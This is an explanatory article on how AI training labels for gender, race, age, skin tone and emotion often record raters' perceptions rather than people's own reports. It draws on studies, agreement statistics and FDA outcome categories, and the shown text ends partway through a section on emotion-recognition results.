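# When AI training labels record what observers perceive instead of what people report or want

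## When does a training label record an observer's judgment instead of a fact about the person?

A training label is the answer attached to an example that a machine-learning system learns from. The example might be a photograph, a voice recording, a social media post or a pair of chatbot replies. The label is the output the system should produce for that example, such as "woman", "angry" or "the second reply is better". Training adjusts the system over many examples so that its outputs match the labels more closely. Developers then usually test the system against more labels from the same source, and they often call these labels "ground truth".

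When a training example concerns a person, its label can come from that person or from someone else. The person pictured, speaking, writing or asking is the subject, and a label the subject supplies is an own-report label. Anyone who labels a case about somebody else is a rater, and a rater's judgment about the subject is an observer label. (Many papers call these "first-party" and "third-party" labels.) Raters are often crowdworkers who earn a few dollars a task, sometimes clinicians or researchers, and now frequently other AI models. Observer labels are much easier to get, because a company can pay raters to label a million photographs from the web but can't easily track down the people in them.

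A few studies have collected both self-reports and observers' labels for the same material. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), 123 social media users in the United States uploaded 729 of their own posts and ticked which of 27 emotions, or "neutral", each post expressed. Six strangers and five language models then labelled each post from the same list.

The choice of source matters most for first-person facts, meaning facts on which a person's own report has special standing. These include identities, felt states and wants. Identity is how someone identifies, for instance by gender or race, and the person's own answer goes a long way towards settling it. A felt state, such as anger or boredom, is something only that person experiences. A want is what someone is after. For example, the asker who typed a question into a chatbot because they needed the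 answer wanted some replies more than others. People's reports of these facts can still be wrong, because people misremember and don't always answer candidly. A later section discusses these problems.

Observers have only outward signs to go on, such as how someone presents, their facial expression or tone of voice, and what they seem to be asking for. *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026) treats self-reports of emotion as records of internal experience and observer labels as records of external perception. Some makers of image datasets make a similar distinction for gender. Annotators for *FACET* (2023), a benchmark for bias in computer vision, recorded "perceived gender presentation" because its makers believed that nobody can determine gender purely from an image.

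### Why a model trained on raters learns the raters

It is tempting to think that a good enough model will see through its labels to the thing they stand for. The mathematics of prediction gives no ground for that. Shalizi (2024), in *Regression*, a chapter of a statistics textbook, derives the relevant result. Let X be the input, Y the recorded label (as a number) and f(X) the model's prediction, and suppose training aims to make the average squared error, E[(Y − f(X))²], as small as possible. For any particular input x, that error splits into two parts:

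V[Y | X = x] + (E[Y | X = x] − f(x))²

The first part is the scatter of the labels around their average, and no prediction can change it. The second part is zero exactly when f(x) equals E[Y | X = x], the average label among cases with that input. That average is therefore the best prediction, whatever the label is for.

Now write R for the rater's label and S for the subject's own. Training on R pushes the model towards E[R | X = x]. If somebody then scores that model against S, its expected squared error is

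V[S | X = x] + (E[S | X = x] − E[R | X = x])²

and the second term is the squared gap between what people with that appearance report, on average, and what raters put down for them. Collecting more labels from the same raters, or building a larger model, leaves the gap where it was. Those things only help the model estimate the raters more exactly. The same holds for yes-or-no labels: code "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0, and the average label is the share of yeses. The usual training objective for classifiers has its minimum at that share too. Real models only approach the ideal, because data and capacity are finite, but what they approach is the rater.

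The gap is zero, and observer labels do no lasting harm, only if raters' mistakes cancel out, with raters overshooting as often as they undershoot for every kind of input. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) illustrates this with height. The average of many measurements with an unbiased ruler approaches a person's true height. On dating websites, both sexes exaggerate their height, but men do so more often and by more. Averaging doesn't remove these errors because they are mostly overstatements.

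*Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) notes that analysts commonly assume stand-in labels differ from true ones by random noise, and points to research that finds a systematic relationship instead, for example between arrests and actual offending. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) uses the term "target variable bias" for problems where a model predicts an available label while the people using it are thinking about something else, such as disease or future job performance. The paper re-examines earlier experiments on human–AI decision-making, only a small fraction of which looked at factors related to this bias.

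Suppose a researcher films 100 people scowling. Asked afterwards, 30 say they were angry; the others were concentrating, were squinting into the light, or had a headache. Raters who watch the clips mark 95 of them as angry. If the clips look too alike for a model to tell apart, a model trained on the raters' labels to give one word per clip will answer "angry" every time. Its answers will match the raters' labels for 95% of the clips and the people's own reports for 30%.

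A second model trained on what the people said will estimate a 0.30 probability of anger, answer "not angry" every time, and be right about 70 of the 100. But a developer whose test set contains only the raters' labels would see a score of 5% and discard the model.

### What the agreement scores measure

Social scientists distinguish reliability from validity. Reliability is how consistent a measurement is, whether between raters or when one rater repeats it a month later. Validity is how well the measurement captures what it is supposed to capture. Jacobs and Wallach borrow two questions to summarize the terms, "can it be repeated?" and "is it right?" They add that validity is always a matter of degree and takes several kinds of evidence to support. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies their framework to language models used as judges, so the terms also apply to raters that aren't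 human.

The simplest of the numerical scores that recur in this literature is accuracy, the share of cases where two sets of labels match. As the scowl example shows, when nearly every label is the same, a model can be highly accurate without distinguishing between cases. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side uses each category, from the observed agreement. The result is then divided by the largest possible improvement over chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

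Precision and recall separate two ways of being wrong. Take one set of labels as the standard. Precision is the share of the model's "angry" verdicts that the standard confirms. Recall is the share of the standard's angry cases that the model catches. F1 combines them, as twice their product divided by their sum, and falls sharply if either is low. For the invented model that always answers "angry", the scores come out like this:

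| Score | Raters as the standard | The people themselves as the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95% | 30% |
| Precision | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| Recall | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| F1 | 0.97 | 0.46 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0 |

Kappa is zero in both columns because the model gives the same answer for every example and so doesn't distinguish between any of them. It still gets a middling F1 of 0.46, so a similar score in real results is not by itself evidence that a model can detect people's feelings.

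Ratings on a numerical scale need a different measure of agreement. Researchers on emotional speech commonly ask for ratings of valence (how pleasant a feeling is) and activation (how calm or excited it is), and compare two sets of ratings with the concordance correlation coefficient (CCC). The CCC is twice the covariance of the two sets, divided by the sum of their variances plus the squared difference between their averages. Unlike an ordinary correlation, it penalises a difference between the averages. If five speakers rate their own excitement 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and an observer rates them 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, the ordinary correlation is 1 and the CCC is 0.5.

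### Why agreement among raters settles so little

High agreement between raters is much weaker evidence of label quality than it looks, though dataset papers commonly report agreement as such evidence and low agreement is a warning. In the scowl example, if a second panel of raters marks exactly the same 95 clips as angry, kappa between the panels is 1, the maximum. Kappa between either panel and the people in the clips is only about 0.04, even if all 30 who were angry are among the 95. The panels agree because they saw the same faces and share the same idea of what a scowl means. Adding a third panel would help average out individual mistakes but would not reduce the shared error, a limit that a later section derives.

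Real labels can behave this way even when no raters are involved. Jacobs and Wallach discuss the models that US health systems use to pick patients for extra care, many of which treat a patient's costs as a measure of the patient's needs. Billing records are very repeatable measurements, but Black and white patients with similar needs had incurred very different costs, partly because their access to care differed. In one model that an outside team analysed, only 18% of the patients selected were Black. Comparing one flawed measure with another doesn't expose the flaw either. A score that uses arrests as a proxy for crime will correlate well with other scores that do the same, and Jacobs and Wallach warn that such a check gives "a false sense of security."

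In Li and colleagues' data, the five language models generally agreed with each other more than the human raters did. They also matched the authors' own labels somewhat better. Averaged over the emotions, the models' F1 against those labels was 0.40, compared with 0.32 for human raters who shared the author's age group, gender and race, and 0.28 for those who differed on at least two of the three. The models' consistency was therefore not a bad sign, but their labels were still far from the authors' own.

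### A vocabulary from clinical trials

Drug regulators face the same problem, because the result of a trial for a pain or itching treatment can depend on who reports whether the patient got better. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts these reports by source. A patient-reported outcome comes straight from the patient, with no one else interpreting the answer. An observer-reported outcome comes from someone, such as a parent, who sees the patient in daily life and reports only signs, events or behaviour. A clinician-reported outcome comes from a trained professional and usually involves medical judgment. A fourth type, the performance outcome, is based on a standard task such as a timed walk. According to the FDA's *Patient-Focused Drug Development Glossary*, only patient reports can measure symptoms known only to the patient, so even a trained clinician's report can't directly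 assess pain intensity. The glossary also separates preferences by source, with one entry for what patients prefer and another for what their caregivers prefer.

The FDA's *Patient-Focused Drug Development* (2025), a non-binding guidance for companies that run trials, discourages proxy reports, in which someone else reports on the patient's experience as if they were the patient. In its main example, itching, a parent's count of how often a child scratches is a legitimate observer report, but a parent who rates the severity of the itch is guessing at something the child should report. Similarly, the guidance's sample questions show that a parent can be asked how often they saw the child holding their stomach, but not how severe the child's pain was.

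Some patients can't answer for themselves. For children of two and under, the guidance suggests measuring observable pain behaviour instead of pain, and saying so. Practice is looser outside the regulators. A caregiver can answer as they think the patient would, or give their own view of how the patient is doing. The EQ-5D, a widely used health questionnaire, has a separate version for each. But *Development of consensus-based considerations for use of adult proxy reporting* (Lapin, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 39 guidelines, manuals and questionnaires and found that only 12 gave proxies any guidance on whose perspective to take.

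A rater who notes that a person's brows are lowered is making an observer report, but one who marks the same clip "angry" is making something much closer to a proxy report. Datasets seldom record this difference. Raters who pick the better of two chatbot replies face the same ambiguity as caregivers, because "better" can mean better by their own standards or by the asker's.

### Three questions to put to any label

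Three questions work as a test for every kind of label discussed here: what is the target (the quantity the model is meant to predict), who is in a position to know it, and whom did the dataset's makers ask? The FDA's advice on choosing a type of report is similar, starting with the concept of interest and the best source for it.

By this test, observers are sometimes a better source than the person being labelled. If the target is height, a stranger's tape measurement is more reliable than the figure on a dating profile. If the target is whether readers find a comment toxic, readers are the right source, even if the writer says it was a joke. For this reason, Li and colleagues accept observer labels for toxicity and hate speech, though they criticise their use for emotion.

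Perception is also the right target for some work on fairness. Suppose an engineer wants to know whether a system that detects pedestrians misses people who look feminine more often than people who look masculine. The detector uses only the image, so apparent gender is what matters, and the engineer needs raters to judge it. Google researchers built a dataset for such checks, with about 454,000 boxes drawn around people in 100,000 photographs. *A Step Toward More Inclusive People Annotations for Fairness* (2021) explains that they replaced the older labels "female" and "male" with "predominantly feminine" and "predominantly masculine". They left out "non-binary" because an image can't show gender identity, which they would use only where people can report it themselves. Annotators could also answer "unknown", and did so for gender presentation in 39.5% of boxes.

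*Data Cards* (Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson, 2022) reproduces the summary sheet that accompanies the dataset. According to the sheet, the labels record how old and how masculine or feminine a person looked to an outsider judging from "visual cues alone", not the person's real age or gender identity. The sheet lists comparing how well a detector works across groups as an approved use of the labels, and gender classification and age classification as unsafe uses.

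## How often do observers' labels for race, gender, age and skin tone contradict the person's own?

In studies that collected both observers' labels and people's own for gender and race, overall agreement mostly exceeds 90%. But the contradictions are concentrated in small groups, where observers' labels can contradict those of half or all of the members. Few datasets allow this comparison, because demographic labels are commonly made without asking the person.

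### How the labels are made

Crowdwork is the most familiar way to collect observers' labels. For *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* (2023), Garcia, Hirota and colleagues started with Google Conceptual Captions, a collection of about 3.3 million captioned web images that developers have used to train several models. They used a program to find people in the images, cropped the images around each person, and showed each crop to three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Cropping removed most of the background, which might have swayed the workers. The workers picked an age band, a gender, an ethnicity and a skin type from fixed lists, and a majority vote settled the labels for each of 35,347 cropped figures. The researchers warn both workers and users of the data that the labels record perceived attributes, not real ones.

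The workers agreed with each other far more on some attributes than on others. The last column gives Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters.

| Attribute | Choices, besides "unsure" | All three workers agreed | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 2 | 92.5% | 0.89 |
| Age | 5 | 48.8% | 0.44 |
| Ethnicity | 8 | 50.9% | 0.41 |
| Skin type | 6 | 27.1% | 0.24 |

The high figure for gender shows that the workers agreed with each other, but not that their labels were correct. The list offered only "man" and "woman", so a non-binary person could appear in the data only as one of those or as a doubtful case. Even the modest agreement on ethnicity may be partly due to the workers' similar backgrounds, according to the paper, as almost three-quarters of them came from the United States.

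Annotators also guess gender when a picture doesn't show it clearly. In *REVISE*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020) picked out people in OpenImages, a large Google photo collection, who appear too small for anyone to judge their gender. Annotators had labeled them male 69% of the time, especially in parks and on outdoor sports fields. A model trained on those labels could learn that a distant figure on a sports field is a man. Google's later labels for part of the same collection include an "unknown" option, which eases the pressure to guess.

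Captions are a cheaper source of gender labels. Garcia and colleagues describe an earlier project that searched the captions in MSCOCO, a standard image collection, for gendered words. The project used these words to assign a binary gender to 33,889 images, leaving out images whose captions mentioned more than one gender. These labels record the nouns chosen by MSCOCO's caption writers, who were crowdworkers looking at the pictures.

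Some tools infer gender from a person's name, without a picture. Barnes, Ellis-Einhorn and colleagues (2026), in *Edge interventions can mitigate demographic and prestige disparities*, used several name-based tools in a study of US computer science faculty. One tool gives "Sally" a 0.984 probability of being female because 98.4% of the Sallys in its sources are recorded as female. This probability describes other people with the same name, and it can change with culture and period. None of the gender tools could return "non-binary".

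In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) automatically labelled nearly 200 million figures in a set of 400 million captioned web images that developers have used to train image generators and other models. A detector drew about 277 million boxes around people, and the team discarded boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels. For gender, three AI models that accept images labelled a sample of three million boxes as "female", "male", "mixed" (several people of different genders) or "unclear". The team kept 100,000 boxes on which the models agreed, though for "mixed" they sometimes accepted two votes out of three. They trained a smaller classifier on most of these boxes and used it to label the whole collection. For race and ethnicity, they searched the captions for country names and related terms, and kept only boxes on which all three models agreed.

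Keeping only cases where the three models agreed makes the accuracy scores hard to interpret. The gender classifier scored 97.2% on held-out boxes, but these came from the same pool of agreed cases. People on whom the models disagreed were mostly absent from both training and testing, and their own answers would probably contradict an observer's label most often.

Two humans also labeled 648 of the images. For race and ethnicity, the average kappa was 0.638 between the classifier and a human, and 0.654 between the two humans. The classifier therefore agreed with a human observer about as well as a second human did. Nobody in the photographs took part at any stage, and the authors stress that the race labels do not account for how people identify.

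Companies that sell software to classify gender from faces typically don't document whether they mean to predict sex or gender identity. In *Fairness through Feedback*, Quaresmini and Zanotti (2025) distinguish sex (bodily features, or the category assigned at birth), gender (which they treat as a matter of self-identification) and gender expression (how someone behaves and presents themselves). A portrait shows some of a person's gender expression, such as hairstyle and make-up, and some features that correlate with sex. A face classifier can learn from both.

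### The same category names, different racial systems

Race labels also depend on who built the dataset. In *One Label, One Billion Faces*, Khan and Fu (2021) tested this on four face datasets that researchers were using to check computer-vision systems for bias. All four had nominally equivalent categories for Black, White, East Asian and South Asian people. Khan and Fu trained a classifier of the same design on each dataset, treating it as an approximation of the rules that the dataset's annotators had followed, and then tested it on the other three datasets.

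| Classifier trained on | Accuracy on its own dataset | Average accuracy on the other three |
|---|---|---|
| BFW | 90.3% | 72.2% |
| FairFace | 85.7% | 81.0% |
| LAOFIW | 80.9% | 76.5% |
| RFW | 93.0% | 80.8% |

These drops may have occurred because annotators of different datasets put similar faces into different categories, or because a classifier was tested on kinds of faces that were missing from its training data. The second explanation is especially plausible for BFW, which has 20,000 pictures of only 800 people. To distinguish between the two, Khan and Fu split each dataset into three parts, trained a classifier on each part, and measured how closely the three classifiers' labels matched on faces from the other datasets. For three of the four datasets, these labels matched more closely than those of the four classifiers trained on full datasets, although each classifier was trained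 on only a third as many faces.

Khan and Fu conclude that the datasets encode conflicting rules. Their result supports this but doesn't settle it, because three slices of one dataset share photographic sources as well as annotators. The difference was also modest, with an average kappa on FairFace's pictures of 0.596 among classifiers trained on the same dataset and 0.549 among classifiers trained on different ones.

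The four classifiers agreed more on some racial categories than on others. Averaged over the datasets, kappa was 0.78 for faces labelled Black, 0.73 for East Asian, 0.645 for South Asian and 0.615 for White. The paper suggests that all four datasets may share a narrow stereotype of who counts as Black. Results from a small extra collection of pictures fit this explanation. The classifiers agreed much more about Gambian faces (0.89) than Ethiopian ones (0.58), and about Icelandic faces (0.94) than Sardinian ones (0.49). These figures are suggestive at best, because each group had only 27 to 49 pictures.

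The classifiers are dated, but researchers have continued to use the categories. Garcia and colleagues took their ethnicity list from FairFace, and Girrbach and colleagues drew on both datasets. The experiment can't show which dataset was closer to the truth, because it had no record of how the people in the pictures identified.

### Labels checked against people's own answers

Barnes and colleagues hired seven undergraduates to list 5,670 computer science professors at 178 US institutions and note the race and gender each appeared to have in a web photograph. They also surveyed the professors, and 820 (about 15%) responded.

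The paper reports that its labels matched the survey for 92% of respondents on race (733 of 797) and 98% on gender (794 of 811). These figures describe a combined procedure, not how well people can judge a photograph. The procedure tried name-based tools first and used the students' judgments only where the name gave too weak a signal, which happened for just 52 respondents on race and 117 on gender. It was also tuned on the same survey answers, which could have inflated its score. For race, accuracy stayed at 92% when the procedure was repeatedly tuned on four-fifths of the answers and tested on the remaining fifth, so any inflation was probably slight. The students agreed with each other on race for 89% of a sample of 283 professors.

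The procedure mislabelled the gender of 17 people. Two were men for whom the students had found no photograph. The other 15 were all the respondents who identified as non-binary, each of whom it labelled as a man or a woman. Accuracy was therefore 99.7% for men and women and zero for non-binary people. The students had labelled three of the 15 as non-binary, but the name tools ran first and their labels overrode the students'.

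Race showed the same pattern, but less strongly. The procedure was right for more than 90% of White, Indian and East Asian respondents and did worse for smaller groups, often labelling Black or Middle Eastern respondents as White. No outside observer could have avoided some of the mismatches. Among respondents who wrote "Jewish" in the survey's text box, some had ticked "White" and others "Middle Eastern / North African". The procedure assigned "White" to every name it identified as Jewish.

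Overall accuracy is the sum of w × a over all the groups, where w is a group's share of the people and a is the fraction of that group whose labels are right. A group that makes up 2% of the people can therefore lower overall accuracy by at most two percentage points, even if all of its labels are wrong.

Researchers need to seek out small groups to measure errors in them. *How Computers See Gender* (Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker, 2019) tested commercial classifiers from Amazon, Clarifai, IBM and Microsoft on 2,450 clear Instagram portraits, 350 for each of seven gender hashtags that the posters had used. On average, the services were right for 98.3% of the pictures tagged as women and 97.6% of those tagged as men. The figure fell to 87.3% for trans women and 70.5% for trans men, and Amazon's service was right for only 61.7% of trans men. Accuracy for the agender, genderqueer and non-binary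 hashtags was zero by definition, because the services could only return male or female.

In ordinary use, overall accuracy would barely reflect these failures. If such a service labeled 10,000 people, of whom 60 were trans men or women and 40 were non-binary, its overall accuracy at the average rates above would be about 97.5%, compared with 98.0% without those 100 people. Confidence scores don't reliably reveal the errors either. Clarifai's service was the only one to misclassify a woman with a ponytail and a leather jacket, and it did so with a confidence of 0.951.

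A hashtag is a less precise self-report than a survey answer. Many trans men also call themselves men, so the pictures tagged as men may include some of them. Trans people who say online that they are trans may also look different, on average, from those who don't. The services tested were 2019 products, and current ones may have different error rates. It is still common to have no category for non-binary people, though, and Girrbach and colleagues had none either.

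### Race on death certificates

US death certificates provide a much larger comparison, spanning decades. A funeral director usually fills in the dead person's race, and is supposed to ask the next of kin but may rely on observation alone. *The Validity of Race and Hispanic-origin Reporting on Death Certificates* (Arias, Heron and Hakes, 2016) compares the certificates with the same people's earlier answers to the Current Population Survey, a large government survey. One member of a household often answers that survey for everyone, so some of the "self-reports" came from a relative. The table shows how often the certificate matched the survey in two earlier periods.

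| Group in the survey | Deaths in 1979–1989 | Deaths in 1990–1998 |
|---|---|---|
| White | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Black | 98.8% | 98.1% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 84.4% | 89.7% |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 55.1% | 55.2% |

For deaths in 1999–2011, Arias and colleagues estimated misclassification at 3% for Asians and Pacific Islanders and 40% for American Indians and Alaska Natives. These percentages appear to compare each group's total deaths in the survey and certificate data, so they aren't a continuation of the table. Totals can be more accurate than individual labels because people wrongly added to a group offset people wrongly left out. For American Indians and Alaska Natives, the ratio of the survey count to the certificate count fell from 1.45 in the first period to 1.30 in the second, but the share of individuals whose race was recorded correctly on the certificate hardly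 changed.

These errors distort death rates, which are calculated by dividing the number of deaths on certificates by the population size from census answers. When a certificate records an American Indian as white, the death is left out of the American Indian total but the person is still counted in the American Indian population, so the death rate looks lower than it is.

Funeral directors' habits may explain part of this. According to *Challenges with misclassification of American Indian/Alaska Native race and Hispanic ethnicity*, conversations with funeral directors in North Carolina suggest that they record someone as American Indian only when there is an obvious sign of tribal membership. They or a medical examiner may go by skin colour, hair, clothing or tattoos, and a Hispanic-sounding surname can lead them to record "Hispanic and white". Their expectations probably matter too, since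 earlier work by Arias's team found that death certificates were more accurate for American Indians in counties where more of them lived.

Stereotypes about how people die also affect the labels. *Cause of Death Affects Racial Classification on Death Certificates* (Noymer, Penner and Saperstein, 2011) compared nearly 23,000 certificates from 1993 with what someone close to the person, usually the next of kin, later reported in a survey. The two sources disagreed for only 1.1% of certificates overall, and for 8.8% of those that recorded the person as American Indian. The 8.8% reflects precision, whereas the much worse figures in the table reflect recall. Most people recorded as American Indian belonged in the category, but the certificates missed many others who did.

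The race recorded on death certificates varied with cause of death. Among people whose relatives had given the same race, the odds of being recorded as "American Indian" were 2.9 times higher for those who had died of cirrhosis or chronic liver disease. The odds of being recorded as "Black" were 2.4 times higher for homicide victims. Controlling for characteristics such as income, occupation and region raised these ratios to 3.5 and 4.4.

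Noymer and colleagues estimate that only 204 of the 12,937 homicide victims officially recorded as Black in 1993 would have been recorded as another race if their next of kin had decided. They don't treat the relatives' answers as the true ones, and they had no answers from the people who died. Still, the pattern matters for anyone who trains a model on such records, because errors that vary with the cause of death can exaggerate the differences between groups that a researcher wants to measure. Random errors would mostly blur those differences.

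### Age and skin tone have a third answer

People can be wrong about their own age or skin tone. Researchers can check both their answers and observers' labels, using birth records for age and, for skin tone, an instrument that measures how much light the skin reflects.

Observers' age labels are useful even when the goal is to predict real age. APPA-REAL, a face dataset released in 2017, gives the person's real age and the average of about 38 guesses for each of its 7,591 photographs. Averaging cancels most of the individual errors and leaves the apparent age, which is how old the person looks to people in general. The dataset's makers showed that a system could estimate real age by first predicting apparent age and then predicting the difference between the two. Apparent age is a good intermediate target because it depends on what the picture shows, whereas two people who look the same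 age can have different real ages. The second step has to be trained on real ages as well as guesses.

For skin tone, observers' labels and people's own reports are both weak. The workers whom Garcia and colleagues hired used the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to sort skin into six types by how it reacts to sunlight. Merging the six types into "lighter" and "darker" raised the workers' agreement from a kappa of 0.24 to 0.59. Lighting in the photograph is one likely source of disagreement. In 2021 John Howard and colleagues, who study the testing of biometric systems, compared readings from a skin-measuring device with photographs and with people's own answers to a Fitzpatrick questionnaire. Estimates of lightness varied considerably between photographs of the same person, and the questionnaire predicted measured skin tone poorly. People may know how easily they burn but still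 misjudge how much light their skin reflects. The device is the better source for testing whether a camera works equally well on dark and light skin.

In January 2026, OpenAI began rolling out age prediction in ChatGPT, which estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18. It uses signals such as how long the account has existed, when and how the person uses the service, and the age they gave. If the system classifies the user as probably a minor, ChatGPT applies extra protections, even if the user has declared an adult age. An adult misclassified as a minor can regain full access by verifying their age, for example with a selfie.

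The case for overriding a user's stated age is that teenagers can easily enter a false birth date and have a motive to do so. An adult who is wrongly restricted can also undo the restriction, with some inconvenience and loss of privacy, while a missed teenager may go on seeing material that the company wants to keep from minors. None of this reasoning applies to gender identity, where no birth record could prove the person wrong.

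### When a bias audit needs the observer's label

Discrimination often depends on what other people perceive. A landlord who turns away a prospective tenant for being Black may know only a name and a face, and the decision doesn't depend on how the tenant would answer a census question. Barnes and colleagues make this argument for collecting perceived race and gender. Khan and Fu criticize racial categories but cite a similar argument against ignoring them.

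Airbnb's Project Lighthouse, launched in 2020 with the civil-rights group Color Of Change, measures whether guests of different perceived races have different success in booking a place to stay. An outside partner assigns each guest a perceived race from their first name and profile photo, the kind of cues a host might act on. Asking guests how they identify would measure something slightly different, and only for guests willing to reply.

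As with the pedestrian detector, observer labels can be appropriate for audits of training data, because the model has only the images and their captions to learn from. Girrbach and colleagues found that LAION-400M linked men, and people whom their classifier labelled as Black or Middle Eastern, with crime-related content more than expected. They also found that counts of how often each perceived gender appeared with particular words predicted 60–70% of the gender bias in two models trained on the data. Observer labels suited this work, and nobody could have surveyed the people in 100 million web images.

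However, the argument only covers labels that capture the relevant observer's perception. A recruiter reading a CV without a photograph reacts to a name, so labels based on faces would be wrong for auditing recruiters. A crowdworker in the United States may also see race differently from a host in Brazil. Where observers disagree, as they often did about ethnicity in the crowdworker data, a majority vote hides the disagreement, which matters because someone whom half of all observers see as Black may face discrimination from that half. An auditor would do better to keep every rater's answer, as Garcia and colleagues do in the data they release.

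The outcome under study can also change how observers perceive a person's race. Noymer and colleagues cite research in which survey interviewers became less likely to see an American as white after that person had been in prison, lost a job or fallen into poverty. If poverty affects observers' labels, a comparison of incomes by perceived race will overstate how much race affects income. Labels made from an old photograph, or before the outcome was known, would reduce the problem.

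Much disadvantage stems from things a stranger may not see, such as family wealth, past access to health care and tribal membership. A health agency that wants to know whether American Indians die younger has to count those whom a funeral director would take for white. For transgender people, the mismatch between the two labels can itself be the harm. If observers and a system both label a trans man female, an audit that uses only observer labels would count him as a correctly classified woman. Detecting the error requires comparing the observers' label with his own.

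The argument for using observer labels in audits applies to groups, and it gives little support to using them for decisions about individuals. Barnes and colleagues say that their own labels describe patterns across a population, not how particular people identify. Giggle, a social app for women, used such labels to decide whom to admit. *Facing Identity* (2024) describes how the app ran face-based gender recognition on would-be members and let in only those it classified as women. Errors that hardly affect a statistic about millions of users could still keep a particular woman out of the app.

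Quaresmini and Zanotti propose that users should be able to correct a gender classifier's output, much as someone can correct a person who has misgendered them. That would fix many individual errors, although some people reject all the available categories. But if the user's correction always overrides the classifier, the classifier is largely redundant, because the system could ask users for their gender instead of analysing their faces.

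## Do ratings of faces and voices match what the person felt?

In most studies that collected both, observers' ratings matched people's own reports loosely at best. Strangers who hear natural speech can partly tell how pleasant the speaker feels, but in a test published in January 2026, their ratings of the speakers' excitement were unrelated to the speakers' own ratings. People's faces show the expected expression in only a minority of emotional moments. Such comparisons are rare because feelings change from minute to minute, so researchers have to interrupt people to ask about them or replay the event soon afterwards. Rietveld (2020), in *The Effect of Temporal Supervision on the Prediction of Self-reported Emotion*, calls continuous self-reports intrusive and expensive, and describes outside annotators' labels as the usual substitute.

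### Felt, expressed and perceived emotion

Expressed emotion, which is what shows in the face, voice or posture, is an intermediate step between the emotion a person feels and the one an observer perceives. Nikolic, Kret and colleagues (2026) use much the same division in *How and Why Emotions are Expressed*, which introduces a journal issue on the subject. In that issue, Lee and colleagues review 49 neuroscience articles and conclude that what people express can partly differ from what they feel, because control systems in the front of the brain regulate how much of a feeling shows on the face.

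An observer's label can therefore be wrong because the speaker hid a feeling or displayed one they didn't have, or because the observer misread the display. More careful raters would misread fewer displays, but they can't recover a feeling that left no trace in the recording. This may be why early searches for the traits of accurate perceivers, described in Zaki et al. (2009), found no consistent ones. According to the same paper, later work suggests that accuracy may depend more on how openly the other person expresses emotion.

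The standard training datasets mostly label perceived emotion. MSP-Podcast contains 237 hours of podcast speech from 2,172 speakers, labeled by outside raters. AffectNet, a widely used face dataset, pairs photographs from web searches with annotators' labels. Other face datasets show people posing an expression on request, and the label is the expression they were asked to pose, whether or not they felt the emotion.

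A few collections include the subject's own report, among them BP4D+, a set of recordings of people's faces during tasks meant to provoke emotion. Hinduja, Canavan and Yin (2020), in *Recognizing Perceived Emotions from Facial Expressions*, note that little work has tried to predict such reports. They call the reported feelings "perceived emotions", the term most papers use for the observer's judgment, so a reader has to check who supplied the labels in each paper.

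### Trained on listeners, tested on speakers

El-Tawil and colleagues tested whether models trained on observers' labels can predict what speakers say they felt. They trained WavLM on speech audio, and Longformer and ModernBERT on transcripts, using the observer labels in MSP-Podcast. They then tested the models on two other datasets that have both observer labels and speakers' own reports.

MuSE contains 273 natural monologues of about two minutes each, which the speakers rated for valence and activation as soon as they finished. IEMOCAP contains acted conversations. After watching the recording, the actors rated themselves for 2,411 clips averaging four seconds.

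Before testing any model, El-Tawil and colleagues compared the labels with each other. The concordance correlation (CCC) between observers and speakers was as follows.

| Dataset | Activation | Valence |
|---|---|---|
| MuSE | −0.04 | 0.30 |
| IEMOCAP | 0.56 | 0.78 |

The MuSE figures compare ratings of different lengths of speech. Speakers gave one rating for a whole monologue, which can't reflect changes over two minutes of talk, while observers rated segments of about 12 seconds. When the researchers averaged the observers' ratings over each monologue, agreement on valence rose slightly, to 0.35, but agreement on activation fell to −0.18. A CCC is negative only when the covariance is negative, so observers, if anything, rated the speakers who reported more excitement as slightly calmer.

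The models' scores followed from this. The table gives the CCC of each model's predictions with the observers' labels and with the speakers' own.

| Test | Model input | Against observers | Against speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSE, activation | Speech | 0.48 | 0.03 |
| MuSE, activation | Text | 0.11 | 0.05–0.08 |
| MuSE, valence | Speech | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| MuSE, valence | Text | 0.62–0.64 | 0.31–0.32 |
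| IEMOCAP, activation | Speech | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| IEMOCAP, activation | Text | 0.34–0.38 | 0.34–0.35 |
| IEMOCAP, valence | Speech | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| IEMOCAP, valence | Text | 0.39–0.41 | 0.37–0.39 |

Valence scores on MuSE fell a long way when measured against the speakers' own ratings, and the text models lost about half of their score. Valence is still sometimes described as the success in these results because its scores stay near 0.3, while activation scores drop to almost nothing.

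The speech model was not to blame for its sharp drop on activation, because even a perfect imitation of the observers would have scored below zero against the MuSE speakers, as the observers did. For valence on MuSE, the models came about as close to the speakers as the observers had. Imitating the observers better could have helped much only for valence on IEMOCAP, where the observers' agreement with the actors was 0.78 and the best model's was 0.42. A developer with only observer labels couldn't have distinguished these cases, and would have seen the speech model do better at activation than at valence on both datasets.

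Changing the training didn't improve activation scores much either. El-Tawil and colleagues trained the models further on the IEMOCAP actors' own ratings and tested them on MuSE again. The text models reached 0.12–0.13 for activation. The speech model's activation score stayed at zero, and its valence score dropped from 0.26 to 0.04, possibly because what it learned from actors didn't carry over to ordinary speakers. OpenAI's language model gpt-oss-20B, given the MuSE transcripts without any extra training, scored 0.04 for activation and 0.34 for valence, much like the specialised text models.

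### When the subject matters to the speaker

The most encouraging result concerns how much the topic mattered to the speaker. El-Tawil and colleagues suspected that feelings show more when people talk about something personally significant. They had gpt-oss-20B score each sample's significance from 1 to 5, using criteria such as whether the speaker was describing something real or hypothetical, and personal or external. They checked a random tenth of the scores for obvious errors.

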